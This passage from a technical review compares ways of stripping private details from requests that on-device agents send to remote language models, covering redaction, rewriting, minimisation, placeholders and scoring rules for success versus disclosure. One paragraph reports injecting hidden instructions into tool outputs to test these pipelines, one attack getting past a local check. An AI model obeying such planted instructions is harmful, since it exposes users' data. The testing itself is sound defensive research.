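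The privacy advantage of minimisation depends on the measure. Minimisation was only two points better than redaction on overall leakage severity, but the gaps were larger for facts added from the working state and for what an attacker could recover. This fits PrivScope's design, which applies its strictest rules to stored information.

Minimisation was the only treatment that did well on both privacy and search quality. Redaction protected privacy fairly well but produced poor searches, while the generic rewrite produced good searches but protected privacy less well. The evidence that minimisation beats redaction is convincing. The evidence that it beats rewriting in general is much less so, because the rewrite prompt emphasised keeping useful details. Seeam and colleagues didn't test PrivScope against PAPILLON, PUFT or a trained rewriter, which all decide more explicitly what to remove.

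The effect of the rewriting prompt also varied with the local model. Although the prompt was meant to reduce disclosure, two of the five models tested made the payload longer, phi3 by 33% and Llama 3.1 by 21%.

### What the treatments cost in time and money

On a laptop with an M2 Pro chip, Presidio took 0.04 seconds per payload, the generic rewrite 2.0 seconds and PrivScope 3.1 seconds. The necessity check took two-thirds to three-quarters of PrivScope's time and abstraction took nearly all the rest, because both steps use the local model. A larger model isn't always slower. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 3.8 seconds because it wrote short payloads, which left fewer items to judge.

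A user waiting for a list of dentists may not notice a three-second delay, but over 20 delegated calls it would add up to about a minute. PAPILLON and PUFT should take longer than the generic rewrite on the same device, because PAPILLON uses the local model again to merge the reply and PUFT goes through three stages before sending anything.

The remote provider's charges were small for every treatment. Seeam and colleagues estimated them per 1,000 tasks at May 2026 prices:

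| Remote model | Rewriting | Minimisation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.137 | $0.119 | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.64 | $1.42 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.689 | $0.529 | 23% |

Redaction cost the least, though many of its calls didn't produce a useful list. Seeam and colleagues say rewriting cost more because the local model added clarifying details, and the longer prompts led to longer replies.

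Siyan and colleagues also found that their pipeline lengthened replies, by an average of 136 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), while shortening prompts by an average of 194. GPT-4o-mini output costs four times as much as input, so the total cost of 237 requests rose from $0.063 to $0.076. Shortening the payload therefore does not always save money, though at these prices the difference is unlikely to determine which treatment a developer chooses.

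### PAPILLON's 2024 results and later reruns

PAPILLON provided the first evidence that rewriting could outperform redaction in this setting. Its tuned pipeline scored 85.5% on quality, compared with 77.2% for redacted requests and 88.2% for unprotected ones. The tuned pipeline's leakage was 7.5%.

The pipeline needed tuning to be useful. With its initial prompts and Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, it scored 71.8%, about ten points below that model answering alone. The pipeline was sending poor prompts to a stronger model, and merging in the replies made the answers worse.

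The effect of tuning varied between local models. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's quality from 41.2% to 58.0%, but also raised its leakage from 27.8% to 39.3%. For Mistral-7B, it reduced leakage from 36.9% to 11.9% and barely changed quality.

A better remote model helped PAPILLON only a little. Across the four remote models that Siyan and colleagues tried, quality on unprotected requests ranged from 64.3% to 91.0%, but PAPILLON's quality ranged only from 83.8% to 87.4%. With GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the four, the pipeline scored 3.6 points lower than sending the request unprotected. Either the local model or the treated prompt probably limited the pipeline's gains.

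A 2026 rerun was far less favourable. Liu and colleagues tested the tuned version of PAPILLON on the same benchmark and found that it gave acceptable answers to only 24.9% of requests, with 2.75% leakage. PUFT did about as badly, with acceptable answers to 25.0% to 28.8% of requests, depending on the version. Liu and colleagues' own system reached 58.1% with 14.8% leakage in its more private mode, and 77.1% with 49.1% leakage in its more useful mode.

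The two studies tested PAPILLON differently, so the fall from 85.5% to 24.9% doesn't mean that it got worse. Liu and colleagues used a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared each answer with a response to the original request. Siyan and colleagues had compared PAPILLON's answers with those ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave real users, which may have been easier to match. The local model behind PAPILLON may also have differed, and Liu and colleagues don't name the remote model they used for this comparison. The 2024 score therefore shows that PAPILLON could match chatbot answers of that time, but not how close it would come to a current model's answers.

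### Why the rankings reverse on DelegateCI-Bench

Huang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o as the remote model, and tested on 1,600 requests held out from training. In the table, a leak means that at least one non-essential sensitive detail reached GPT-4o. Quality on general requests means parity with the answer GPT-4o gives without protection, and accuracy on medical requests is the share of exam questions answered correctly.

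| System | Leaks, general | Quality, general | Leaks, medical | Accuracy, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | – | 100% (by definition) | – | 79.5% |
| Local model alone | 0% | 87.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |

Presidio leaked the most of any system on general requests and the least on medical ones. The general requests contain details such as religion, salary and hobbies, which have no fixed form for a detector to recognise. In the medical requests, the researchers added the non-essential details to exam questions, and only 0.6% of those details got past Presidio. Nearly all of the added details were probably names, dates and other types it is built to find. The 1.8% may therefore reflect how the researchers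 wrote the test more than how well redaction protects medical information.

PAPILLON showed the opposite pattern, leaking more on medical requests than on general ones with all three local models. One likely reason is that it copied more of the medical text. With the two larger local models, it kept more details, both essential and non-essential, on medical requests than on general ones. The local model can turn a request for a letter into a generic prompt, but it can't easily do that with a clinical case whose answer depends on the particulars.

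On the medical questions, PAPILLON with Llama-3.1-8B also scored 11.5 points below the local model alone. The user would have disclosed unnecessary details in almost half the requests and received worse answers than if they had sent nothing. But with Qwen2.5-7B as the local model, PAPILLON scored 59.0%, compared with 47.3% for Qwen alone. Qwen's payloads kept 80.6% of the essential details, while Llama's kept only 61.7%. With Llama, GPT-4o may have answered incomplete questions, and Llama may then have used those answers instead of its own.

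### Why redaction lost so many medical answers

Presidio kept 95.3% of the essential medical details, yet accuracy fell by 15.3 points. The missing details can't easily account for the drop. Each question had 3.83 essential details on average, so Presidio removed about 0.18 per question. Even if each removed detail came from a different question, only about 18% of questions would have lost one. GPT-4o would have answered about four-fifths of those correctly without redaction, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by about 14 points, less than the observed drop.

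Some of the damage probably doesn't show up in the retention score. The matching rule counts a detail as kept if the treated text is close enough in meaning, so "chest pain for DATE" could match "chest pain for two weeks", even though the duration can decide the diagnosis in an exam question. The labels may also have left out facts that mattered, or GPT-4o may have misinterpreted the placeholders.

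The comparison between Presidio and the other systems isn't fully controlled either, because Huang and colleagues scored GPT-4o's reply for Presidio but the local model's final answer for the others. Having the local model write the final answer for Presidio too could have raised its score by restoring the missing facts, or lowered it by letting a weaker model change a correct answer.

Among the three rewriting methods, the trained rewriter had the most consistent results, with low leakage in both domains and the highest medical accuracy with every local model. But it was the only system trained on this benchmark. Its 3.9-point lead over PUFT on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points even if the test had included all 950 medical requests. Its 13-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B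 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The systems differed less on GPT-4o-mini's broader check for privacy problems. It found at least one problem in 86.2% of Presidio's outputs, 76.4% of PAPILLON's, 70.4% of PUFT's and 68.4% of the trained rewriter's.

### Which results hold across the studies

All three studies found that redaction by type makes the remote model's reply worse. The loss was 11 points in PAPILLON's test, 14 points with GPT-4o-mini and 26 with Gemini in PrivScope's, and 11 and 15 points on the two parts of DelegateCI-Bench. All three scored the remote reply before a local model could repair it. Only PrivScope scored the other treatments at the same stage, so its test compares payloads most fairly. The other two tests may overstate how much a user would lose.

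Across the studies, redaction also misses many sensitive details that have no recognisable type. Presidio leaked at least one listed fact in 94% of PrivScope's tasks and 89.6% of DelegateCI-Bench's general requests. The medical exam questions are the exception, probably because the added details were easy to detect.

Results differ on which treatment leaks least and whether rewriting beats redaction on task success. On general requests, PAPILLON did better than Presidio with the two larger local models but worse with the smallest, and its medical accuracy was lower than Presidio's with all three. The detail a request needs can vary even between medical tests. PrivScope's requests are about booking an appointment, so "dental concern" can replace a precise symptom without harming the search. In an exam question, the same replacement might remove the symptom that determines the answer. A developer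 would have to recalibrate PrivScope's levels of abstraction for diagnosis and might find that few details can be made vaguer.

The remote models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may lose less accuracy on exam questions when text is redacted, since the offline search by Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li generally found that stronger models needed fewer details. But even a stronger model can't find a dentist near an address it never received. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a payload hides, so recovery rates measured with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably understate what a provider could learn today. The local models are equally old, and better ones could write better payloads and do more of the work without delegating.

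## The same treatments in agents that take many steps

Many agents let the remote model plan a whole task rather than answer a single call. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool, sometimes for ten steps or more. For example, if Ana asks her agent to move her dental appointment to a day when she is free, the remote model has to look up the appointment, check her calendar for a free day and change the booking.

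Treating only Ana's request is no longer enough, because the booking system may return her date of birth, an appointment number and the dentist's notes, none of which she typed. The dentist must also have the same label throughout, because a remote model that receives PERSON_1 in one message and PERSON_2 in the next may plan for two people. Abstraction can also remove details that a tool needs. A search can work with "Leith" instead of a street address, but a booking system can't move "an appointment next week" without the appointment number.

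### Planning over typed placeholders

In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose remote model plans with typed placeholders. In their example, Alice has a bank balance of $1,234, owes $1,000 in rent, and wants to know what will be left. The remote model receives only the placeholders BALANCE and RENT. It can still write the correct plan, subtract(BALANCE, RENT), and the device fills in the numbers and gets $234.

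The system works in a loop:

1. The local model reads the request and the user's checklist of private categories. It proposes pairs, each made up of a sensitive string and a token to replace it.
2. A program puts the strings back into the treated text. If this reproduces the original exactly, it stores all the pairs in a registry. Otherwise, it stores only those whose string really occurs in the text.
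3. The program replaces every registered string with its token and sends the result.
4. The remote model writes a tool call containing tokens. The program restores the real values and runs the tool.
5. The local model reads the result of that step and writes short findings. These go through the same treatment before the remote model sees them.

The loop ends when both models agree that the task is finished, or after ten steps. If a tool returns a record with named fields, such as "phone", the program can use the field names instead of the local model to choose the tokens.

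Entries stay in the registry permanently, which keeps names consistent and lowers the risk of revealing a name that appears repeatedly. Suppose a name appears in ten messages and the local model has a 5% chance of missing it each time. Without a registry, the chance that at least one message reveals the name is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the misses are independent. With a registry, the chance is 5%, because the name gets out only if the local model misses it in the first message.

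The registry also preserves mistakes. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the local model registered the ordinary words "highest", "species" and "camera" as numbers, so the program would mask them in later messages. In another, a question about Aruba went to the remote model unchanged, and "Aruba" entered the registry only afterwards.

A token also reveals what kind of value it replaces, which Yuan and colleagues do not try to protect. The tools receive the real values, so if a tool is an outside search engine, its operator sees the query with those values restored.

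### Why noise fails when the remote model does the sum

Another treatment, perturbation, replaces a value with a false but realistic one, often by adding random noise. Suppose Alice's balance changes from $1,234 to $1,500 and her rent from $1,000 to $980. The remote model can now do the subtraction itself and answer $520, without calling a tool. The device can reverse the two replacements, but it has no entry for $520. With placeholders, the remote model can't do the subtraction because BALANCE minus RENT has no numerical value until the device fills in the values.

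Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 maths word problems in which every number was private. Masking the numbers gave 86.0% accuracy with a single cloud agent, while adding noise gave 61.7% to 70.0%. With noise, the system also had to run each tool call a second time with the real values and instruct the model not to reason about the noisy values. Without the second run, accuracy fell to between 1.3% and 3.3%. Without the instruction, it fell to between 33.7% and 38.3%.

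Removing either support made little difference on puzzles about family relationships, where the private values were names. A false name does no harm if solving the puzzle only requires tracking who is whose brother.

Noise can't protect sensitive strings that the detector misses. If the detector finds a share r of them, the agent sends at least a share 1 − r to the remote model unchanged, however strong the noise. On the family puzzles, masking and noise used the same detector, and both leaked about 40% of the names. The local model in PAAC found all the names.

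### How the multi-step test worked

The main test used three sets of tasks. Two came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent can look up and change records in a database while following company rules. Yuan and colleagues ran all 50 Airline and 115 Retail tasks. The third set was 20 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. The local model was Qwen3-4B, the remote model was Gemini 3 Flash, and they ran each task three times.

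They also set four privacy levels. For the customer service tasks, these were:

| Level | What the treatment should hide |
|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing |
| P1 | Internal records returned by tools |
| P2 | Also names, contact details, payment details, order numbers and dates |
| P3 | Also prices and products, including flight numbers and airport codes |

τ²-Bench has its own way of scoring these tasks. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an Airline or Retail task succeeds only if the database is correct at the end and the agent has told the user everything essential. This end-state scoring suits placeholders well. If the program restores the wrong order number, the agent may cancel somebody else's order while its final message still looks fine, and the database check would catch the error.

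Yuan and colleagues don't mention using that check. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare each final answer with the correct one, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with other τ²-Bench scores. A judge that reads only the answer could pass an agent that reports a cancellation it never made. Their examples show tool calls but no conversation with the simulated customer, so their task may also be simpler than the original benchmark.

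The table gives accuracy without protection, then accuracy and leakage at P3. Leakage is the share of listed private strings that survive treatment, so it corresponds to leakage severity. "Pattern substitution" is a single cloud agent with a program that finds private values using an entity recogniser and fixed rules. *PRISM* adds noise to the strings it detects. Yuan and colleagues gave *PRISM* and PAPILLON a tool loop so that both systems could take several steps.

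| System | Retail, no protection | Retail, P3 | Retail leakage, P3 | Airline, no protection | Airline, P3 | Airline leakage, P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern substitution | 59.6% | 28.4% | 53.2% | 88.7% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| PAPILLON | 40.4% | 39.8% | 98.4% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 95.0% |
| PRISM | 32.5% | 10.5% | 56.9% | 76.0% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| PAAC | 89.8% | 58.5% | 16.7% | 84.7% | 64.0% | 15.8% |

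An appendix gives slightly different leakage figures for Retail: 51.5% for pattern substitution, 95.5% for PAPILLON and 16.9% for one version of PAAC. The figures probably differ because the list of private strings changed, since the main text describes one model making the list and the appendix describes three.

PAAC clearly did best on Retail. On Airline, pattern substitution was about as accurate as PAAC but leaked three times as much. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version of PAAC that plans several steps in parallel, which scored ten points below pattern substitution on Airline. The 95% interval ran from a 20.7-point loss to a 0.7-point gain, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the true loss could still be large.

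Airline tasks may depend less on exact values. In the example Yuan and colleagues print, a customer wants to add insurance after booking, which company policy forbids, so an agent can refuse without knowing the customer's name. If many tasks end in refusal, a treatment could hide too much and still score well.

On GAIA at P3, pattern substitution leaked less than PAAC (13.4% against 22.6%), but with only 20 questions the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 23.3% for pattern substitution, 31.7% for the standard version of PAAC and 60.0% for the parallel version. Planning style therefore affected accuracy more than the choice between pattern substitution and standard PAAC did.

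### What the leakage figure leaves out

Yuan and colleagues listed the private strings in each query and searched for them in the treated text. They didn't list values that tools returned later. At P1, where internal records are the only thing to protect, they report leakage as zero by definition because those records never appear in the query. But findings based on the records go back to the remote model, and the local model could miss private information in them.

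The measure therefore leaves out the main new risk of a multi-step agent. PAAC may handle tool results well, especially structured ones, but the 16.7% figure doesn't measure that. A researcher could measure it by collecting every value the database returns during a task and searching for each one in all the messages sent to the remote model. Field names would make most private values easy to label.

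The list also includes much that few users would consider private. On Retail at P2, pattern substitution leaked 19.7% and PAAC leaked 4.1%. At P3, which adds prices and products to the list, pattern substitution leaked 53.2%. PAAC leaked less at both levels, but most of what pattern substitution leaked at P3 may have been product details that anyone can see in the shop. Like PrivScope's leak counts, these figures don't measure over-disclosure.

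Yuan and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the hidden values from everything the remote model received. It recovered 0.7% of them on the maths problems and none on the family puzzles or a set of general knowledge questions. They didn't report this attack for τ²-Bench or GAIA, where longer histories would give an attacker more information.

Tool results can also carry hidden instructions, a risk that Seeam and colleagues excluded. Yuan and colleagues planted such instructions in tool outputs on the same three simpler benchmarks. One attack imitated the local model's prompt and usually got past that model's check on the family puzzles, but the registry still masked the names. No attack caused more than 0.2% of private content to leak.

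### How much of the gain comes from placeholders

With no protection, PAAC scored 89.8% on Retail and the single cloud agent scored 59.6%. Neither system was using placeholders, so they can't explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the local model, which condenses each result before the remote model reads it. On Airline, the standard version of PAAC scored four points below the single agent without protection.

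A test that kept PAAC's architecture and changed only how it found private strings suggests that the architecture does not explain PAAC's whole lead in accuracy, although the gap on Retail at P3, again 30 points, might suggest that it does. The PAAC figures here appear to come from the parallel version.

| Architecture | No protection | Pattern substitution, P3 | Placeholders proposed by the local model, P3 |
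|---|---|---|---|
| Single cloud agent | 59.6% | 28.4% | Not tested |
| PAAC | 90.1% | 35.1% | 57.9% |

Within PAAC, the local model's placeholders scored 22.8 points higher than pattern substitution and cut leakage from 51.5% to 16.9%. This is the closest the study comes to a fixed-workflow comparison, and good evidence that the treatment itself matters. The architecture added 30.5 points without protection but only 6.7 when both systems used pattern substitution. Yuan and colleagues call the two gains independent, but the architecture appears to help much less when the treatment has damaged the text.

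Even PAAC, the better treatment, scored about 32 points lower on Retail under P3 than with no protection. Yuan and colleagues also compared the tool calls in different runs, using two unprotected runs to measure how much the calls vary by chance. On Retail, tool calls overlapped by 84.4% between unprotected runs but by 59.4% between an unprotected run and a P3 run, so hiding the values changed the plans much more than chance did.

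The local processing also takes time. On a computer with an M4 Pro chip, it took 47 seconds for an Airline task at P2. About 30 of those seconds were spent treating the first message, because it contained the user's full record.

### Why PAPILLON leaked 7.5% before and over 85% here

PAPILLON's average leakage was 7.5% in its original test, but it was at least 87% at P2 and P3 on all three benchmarks here. The original test differed from these benchmarks in several ways.

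Siyan and colleagues tuned the system for an 8-billion-parameter local model. Yuan and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model and adapted the system to call tools. They don't describe any tuning. Tuning alone can't account for the gap, since the original system leaked 17.4% without it.

The requests are also very different, and as with the medical questions in DelegateCI-Bench, the task depends on specific details. If the local model removes the order number from a request to cancel an order, the remote model cannot identify which order to cancel. A rewriter that tries to keep the task possible will therefore tend to keep the private details.

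This count also includes more than the original, which covered explicit identifiers such as names. It adds dates and order numbers and, at P3, prices and products. But PAPILLON already leaked 96.6% on Retail at P2, so adding prices and products wasn't the main cause of the high leakage.

The rewriting often seems to have failed. Yuan and colleagues print three examples of PAPILLON's output, and in two of them the text is unchanged. In the third, every number in a maths problem has become "a certain amount" or "a certain percentage", which makes the problem impossible to solve. This failure to rewrite also explains why PAPILLON's accuracy on Retail hardly moved between no protection and P3, since the remote model saw nearly everything in both cases. These results show that a small, apparently untuned rewriter gave almost no protection in this setting, but not how a tuned one would do.

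### Filtering the screen at every step

For agents that use apps and websites, the screen is another source of private data. Minim, a system by Yu and colleagues, removes, masks or keeps each screen element before the remote model sees the screen. A masked password box still looks like a box the agent can fill in.

Yu and colleagues tested Minim on 662 pairs of a task and a screen from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, to which they had added private material such as login codes and notifications. Minim sent about 12% of the screen elements but preserved 99.3% of the buttons, boxes and other controls that the tasks needed.

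They then changed what happened to the elements Minim would have masked:

| Treatment of needed but sensitive elements | Needed elements preserved | Needed controls preserved | Leakage compared with full screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (Minim) | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.10% |
| Remove | 90.5% | 96.5% | 9.89% |
| Send unchanged | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.14% |

The leakage metric is a poor measure of masking, because it counts only content that the task doesn't need, while masking applies to elements that Minim classifies as needed. Sending those elements unchanged raises leakage by only 0.04 points. An agent could send every password and address used in the task with hardly any effect on the score. Testing whether the masked values can be recovered would be a better measure.

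The difference between 99.3% and 96.5% of controls could matter a lot over a whole task, even though it looks small for one screen. If a task needs ten controls and each remains independently of the others, all ten remain about 93% of the time with masking and 70% with removal. This is only an illustration, because Yu and colleagues checked which elements remained and didn't run an agent to the end of a task. They also leave the question of how disclosures build up over long tasks to future work.

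### When the recipient asks a follow-up question

A vague message may protect a detail only until someone asks about it. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with messages that an agent writes to people on a user's behalf. In one example, a user needs time off for a job interview and doesn't want the boss to know. The agent can leave out the reason (suppression), mention an "appointment" (generalisation), or give a different but believable reason, such as a visit to the dentist (which the paper calls a pseudonym).

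They ran 792 such scenarios with seven models, under each of these strategies and with no protection. A simulated recipient replied twice with natural follow-up questions and had no instructions to look for secrets. An attacker model then read the conversation and guessed the private facts. Each exact guess scored 1, and a guess that got only the category right scored 0.5. Except for the increase in exact guesses, the averages below come from the rounded results for the seven models.

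| Strategy | Attacker's score after follow-up | Usefulness of the replies | Increase in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 6.2 points |
| Suppression | 0.16 | 0.82 | 8.3 points |
| Generalisation | 0.24 | 0.81 | 11.8 points |
| Pseudonym | 0.22 | 0.94 | 3.9 points |

Generalisation lost the most protection, because its vague answers prompted questions, and the agents' replies then gradually moved closer to the truth. A test that stopped after the first message would not have detected this loss. With the worst-affected model, exact guesses rose by 16.3 points according to the abstract and 17.7 according to the results section.

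Xiao and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms give the best balance of privacy and usefulness. Suppression had the lowest attacker score with every model, even after the follow-up questions, but pseudonyms led to more useful replies. Part of the pseudonyms' higher attacker score may come from the half marks, since a false reason from the same category as the true one can point the attacker to that category. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both the recipient and the attacker and did most of the judging, so another model in those roles might give different results.

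These pseudonyms are also lies told to a person, which many users wouldn't want from their agent. With a remote planner, they also cause errors, since a false balance leads to the wrong sum. The finding about follow-up questions is more likely to apply to a remote planner, because a model that receives a vague payload can also reply with a request for more detail.

### What carries over from one call to many

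Redaction by type hurt task performance in single calls. Pattern substitution also hurt it in agents that take many steps, halving accuracy on Retail even though the program could restore the values for each tool call. PAPILLON's leakage was low in single calls but did not stay low in these agents. It is unclear whether PrivScope's minimisation would still work over many steps, because Seeam and colleagues tested only one remote call per task. Its necessity check could work on tool results, but a tool would not accept a vaguer form of an order number.

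Typed placeholders solve that problem but can hide information the remote model needs. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the device has no tools for web search, maps or flights, the remote model can't fall back on its own knowledge of a place, because it receives only a token. A remote model that has to find the dentist itself can't act on a request to "find a dentist in CITY_1".

In some settings, a remote model seems able to plan well without the user's details. *PLANTWIN*, which gives a cloud planner only an abstract description of the user's situation, reports that three of four planners stayed within about 4% of the quality they reached with full context. That score measures the plans rather than the finished tasks.

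Ana's agent would probably need both treatments. It could send a vaguer description, "Leith", in plain text when the remote model has to know where to look, and a token, APPOINTMENT_1, when only the booking system needs the number. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Seeam and colleagues tested an agent that chooses between the two for each value as the task goes on.

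## Weighing task completion against disclosure

A developer choosing how to treat payloads usually has two numbers for each option, one for task success and one for disclosure. The single-call comparison on medical appointment requests produced these, with GPT-4o-mini as the remote model:

| Treatment | Task success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 64.3% |
| Rewriting | 86% | 39.6% |
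| Minimisation | 82% | 23.1% |
| Redaction | 73% | 29.3% |

No option is best on both task completion and disclosure, so the choice depends on how much disclosure a completed task is worth. Researchers can combine the two measures in at least four ways, each involving a different value judgement. In the formulas, S is success and D is disclosure.

| Rule | Formula | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
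| Frontier | Drop an option if another has S at least as high and D at least as low, and is better on one of them | More success and less disclosure are both good, with no view on how to trade them |
| Limit | Highest S with D ≤ d, or lowest D with S ≥ s | Nothing can make up for crossing the limit |
| Weighted sum | S − w × D | One point of disclosure always costs w points of success |
| Joint rate | Tasks completed without over-disclosure ÷ all tasks | A success that over-discloses is worth no more than a failure |

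### Applying the rules to the three treatments

Minimisation had higher success and lower recovery than redaction, so someone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to choose redaction. The other three options stay on the frontier. Sending nothing would also be on the frontier, however few tasks it completed, because no other option discloses as little. The nine-point gap in success between minimisation and redaction is within the margin of error, which is about 11 points if we treat the results as separate samples, but the gap was 21 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

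The developer would choose minimisation if recovery were limited to 30%, and rewriting if the limit were 40%. The offline search for the least disclosure did the reverse and set a minimum for usefulness. In this example, the developer would choose minimisation if the minimum success rate were 80%, and rewriting if it were 85%. A limit makes sense when a law or contract sets one. Otherwise its exact position can matter too much, since raising the limit on recovery from 39% to 40% is enough to allow rewriting.

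For the weighted sum, rewriting beats minimisation if:

86 − 39.6w > 82 − 23.1w

4 > 16.5w

w < 0.24

So rewriting is better only if a point of recovery is worth less than about 0.24 points of success. By the same calculation, sending the payload unchanged beats rewriting if w is below 0.04.

| Weight w | None | Rewriting | Minimisation | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **85.7** | 85.2 | 81.5 | 72.4 |
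| 0.1 | 80.6 | **82.0** | 79.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.9 | 66.2 | **70.5** | 58.4 |
| 1 | 22.7 | 46.4 | **58.9** | 43.7 |

A weight of 0.24 is easier to understand as counts. If each task involved four private values, 100 tasks would involve 400. Rewriting would complete four more tasks than minimisation, but the attacker would recover the equivalent of 66 more values. Anyone who prefers rewriting therefore accepts about 16 more recovered values for each extra completed task.

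The threshold is also uncertain, because the four-point gap in success could easily be due to chance. If the true gap were 10 points, the threshold would be 0.61. If there were no gap, minimisation would dominate rewriting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the remote model, the gap was one point and the threshold was 0.06.

### Why averages are not enough

The joint rate needs more information than the other rules. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and over-discloses in 20. The number of tasks it completed cleanly depends on where those 20 leaks fell:

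| Outcome | All leaks in completed tasks | Leaks spread evenly | All leaks in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, clean | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Completed, leaked | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Failed, clean | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Failed, leaked | 0 | 4 | 20 |

In general, if C is the completion rate and L the share of tasks with a leak, the joint rate J lies within these bounds:

max(0, C − L) ≤ J ≤ min(C, 1 − L)

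L has to be a share of tasks, but recovery rates and leakage severity are average shares of facts, so we can't calculate a joint rate from the three pairs above. PrivScope's leakage rate is a share of tasks. At 88% leakage and 82% success, its joint rate would be between 0% and 12%. But that leakage rate includes facts the search needed, so the true share of tasks completed without over-disclosure could be much higher.

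Several studies of agents have measured both task success and disclosure. They measure disclosure to tools, colleagues, customers or the agent itself, so their leak rates don't apply to payloads sent to a remote model, but scoring success and disclosure together raises the same problems.

One is a June 2026 joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how the institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding an employee or booking a flight. A judge model checked each run against a list of yes/no criteria for correctness and for safe handling of data. The Korean institute's runs of the six tasks designed in Singapore included these results:

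| Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% | 23.6% |
| C | 43.3% | 47.5% | 26.7% | 20.6% |

The separate rates slightly favor Model A, which was correct about as often as Model C and safe more often, but Model C was both correct and safe in nearly twice as many runs. A joint rate can therefore reverse a ranking based on the separate rates. The result is weak evidence that Model C is better in general, because each model's 60 runs were ten repeats of six tasks, and half of Model C's joint successes came from a single onboarding task.

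In another task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and wanted the supplier's name and prices. In the Singapore institute's runs, Models A and C were always fully correct but never fully safe.

### Scores that merge the two numbers

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic tasks in which several harmless tool results together imply something sensitive. In the paper's example, an agent preparing an expense report sees a lunch with a recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses, and the report it sends to the user's manager suggests that the user is looking for another job. A leak occurs when the final answer reveals the sensitive conclusion to its reader.

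They combine completion C and leakage L in an H-score:

H = 2 × C × (1 − L) / (C + (1 − L))

The H-score is the harmonic mean of completion and non-leakage, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Six models averaged 98.0% completion and 88.6% leakage, which gives an H-score of 20.4. By the bounds above, between 9.4% and 11.4% of tasks were completed without leakage. Reading the H-score as the share of tasks done properly would therefore overestimate that share by about a factor of two.

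The H-score also weights leakage against completion, and that weight changes with the results. For small changes, one point of leakage counts as much as (C / (1 − L))² points of completion. At 80% completion and 20% leakage, the two count equally. At TOP-Bench's averages, one point of leakage counts as much as about 74 points of completion, a weight few people would choose deliberately.

This affects which method wins. Qiao and colleagues tried several privacy prompts on four models with reasoning switched on:

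| Prompt | Completion | Leakage | H-score | Completion minus leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share only what the task needs | 94.2% | 69.8% | **45.7** | 24.4 |
| Follow privacy law and policy | 99.0% | 73.3% | 41.9 | **25.7** |

The task-needs prompt ranks higher on the H-score, but the law-and-policy prompt ranks higher on a weighted sum with w = 1. The weighted-sum ranking would reverse at a weight of about 1.4.

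Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, multiply instead. Their benchmark has 2,150 business workflows in which each tool should receive only the facts it needs. A clinic's payment tool, for instance, needs the insurance type but not the symptom. Their combined score is:

score = task success × (1 − over-disclosure index / 100)

The index averages five leak rates, most of them counted over pairs of facts and tools instead of over tasks, so multiplying the success and leakage scores does not give a joint rate. Even if the index were a share of tasks, multiplying would give the joint rate only if success and leakage were independent.

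Hu and colleagues also publish the two numbers separately, so readers can draw the frontier themselves. On the synthetic workflows, five of the nine agents are undominated:

| Agent | Task success | Over-disclosure index | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-plus | 97.70 | 27.46 | 70.86 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 97.42 | 24.47 | 73.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.80 | 20.39 | 77.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.90 | 20.31 | 76.44 |
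| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.45 | 19.19 | 74.71 |

No weighted sum would select Claude Opus 4.7 from this list, because it beats GPT-5.5 only if w is above about 11 and beats Gemini 3.5 Flash only if w is below about 3. A limit of 20.35 on the index would select it. The gap of 0.08 between it and GPT-5.5 is small enough to be noise, but even when differences are real, weighted sums can miss options in the middle of a frontier that a limit would select.

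### Counting only completed tasks

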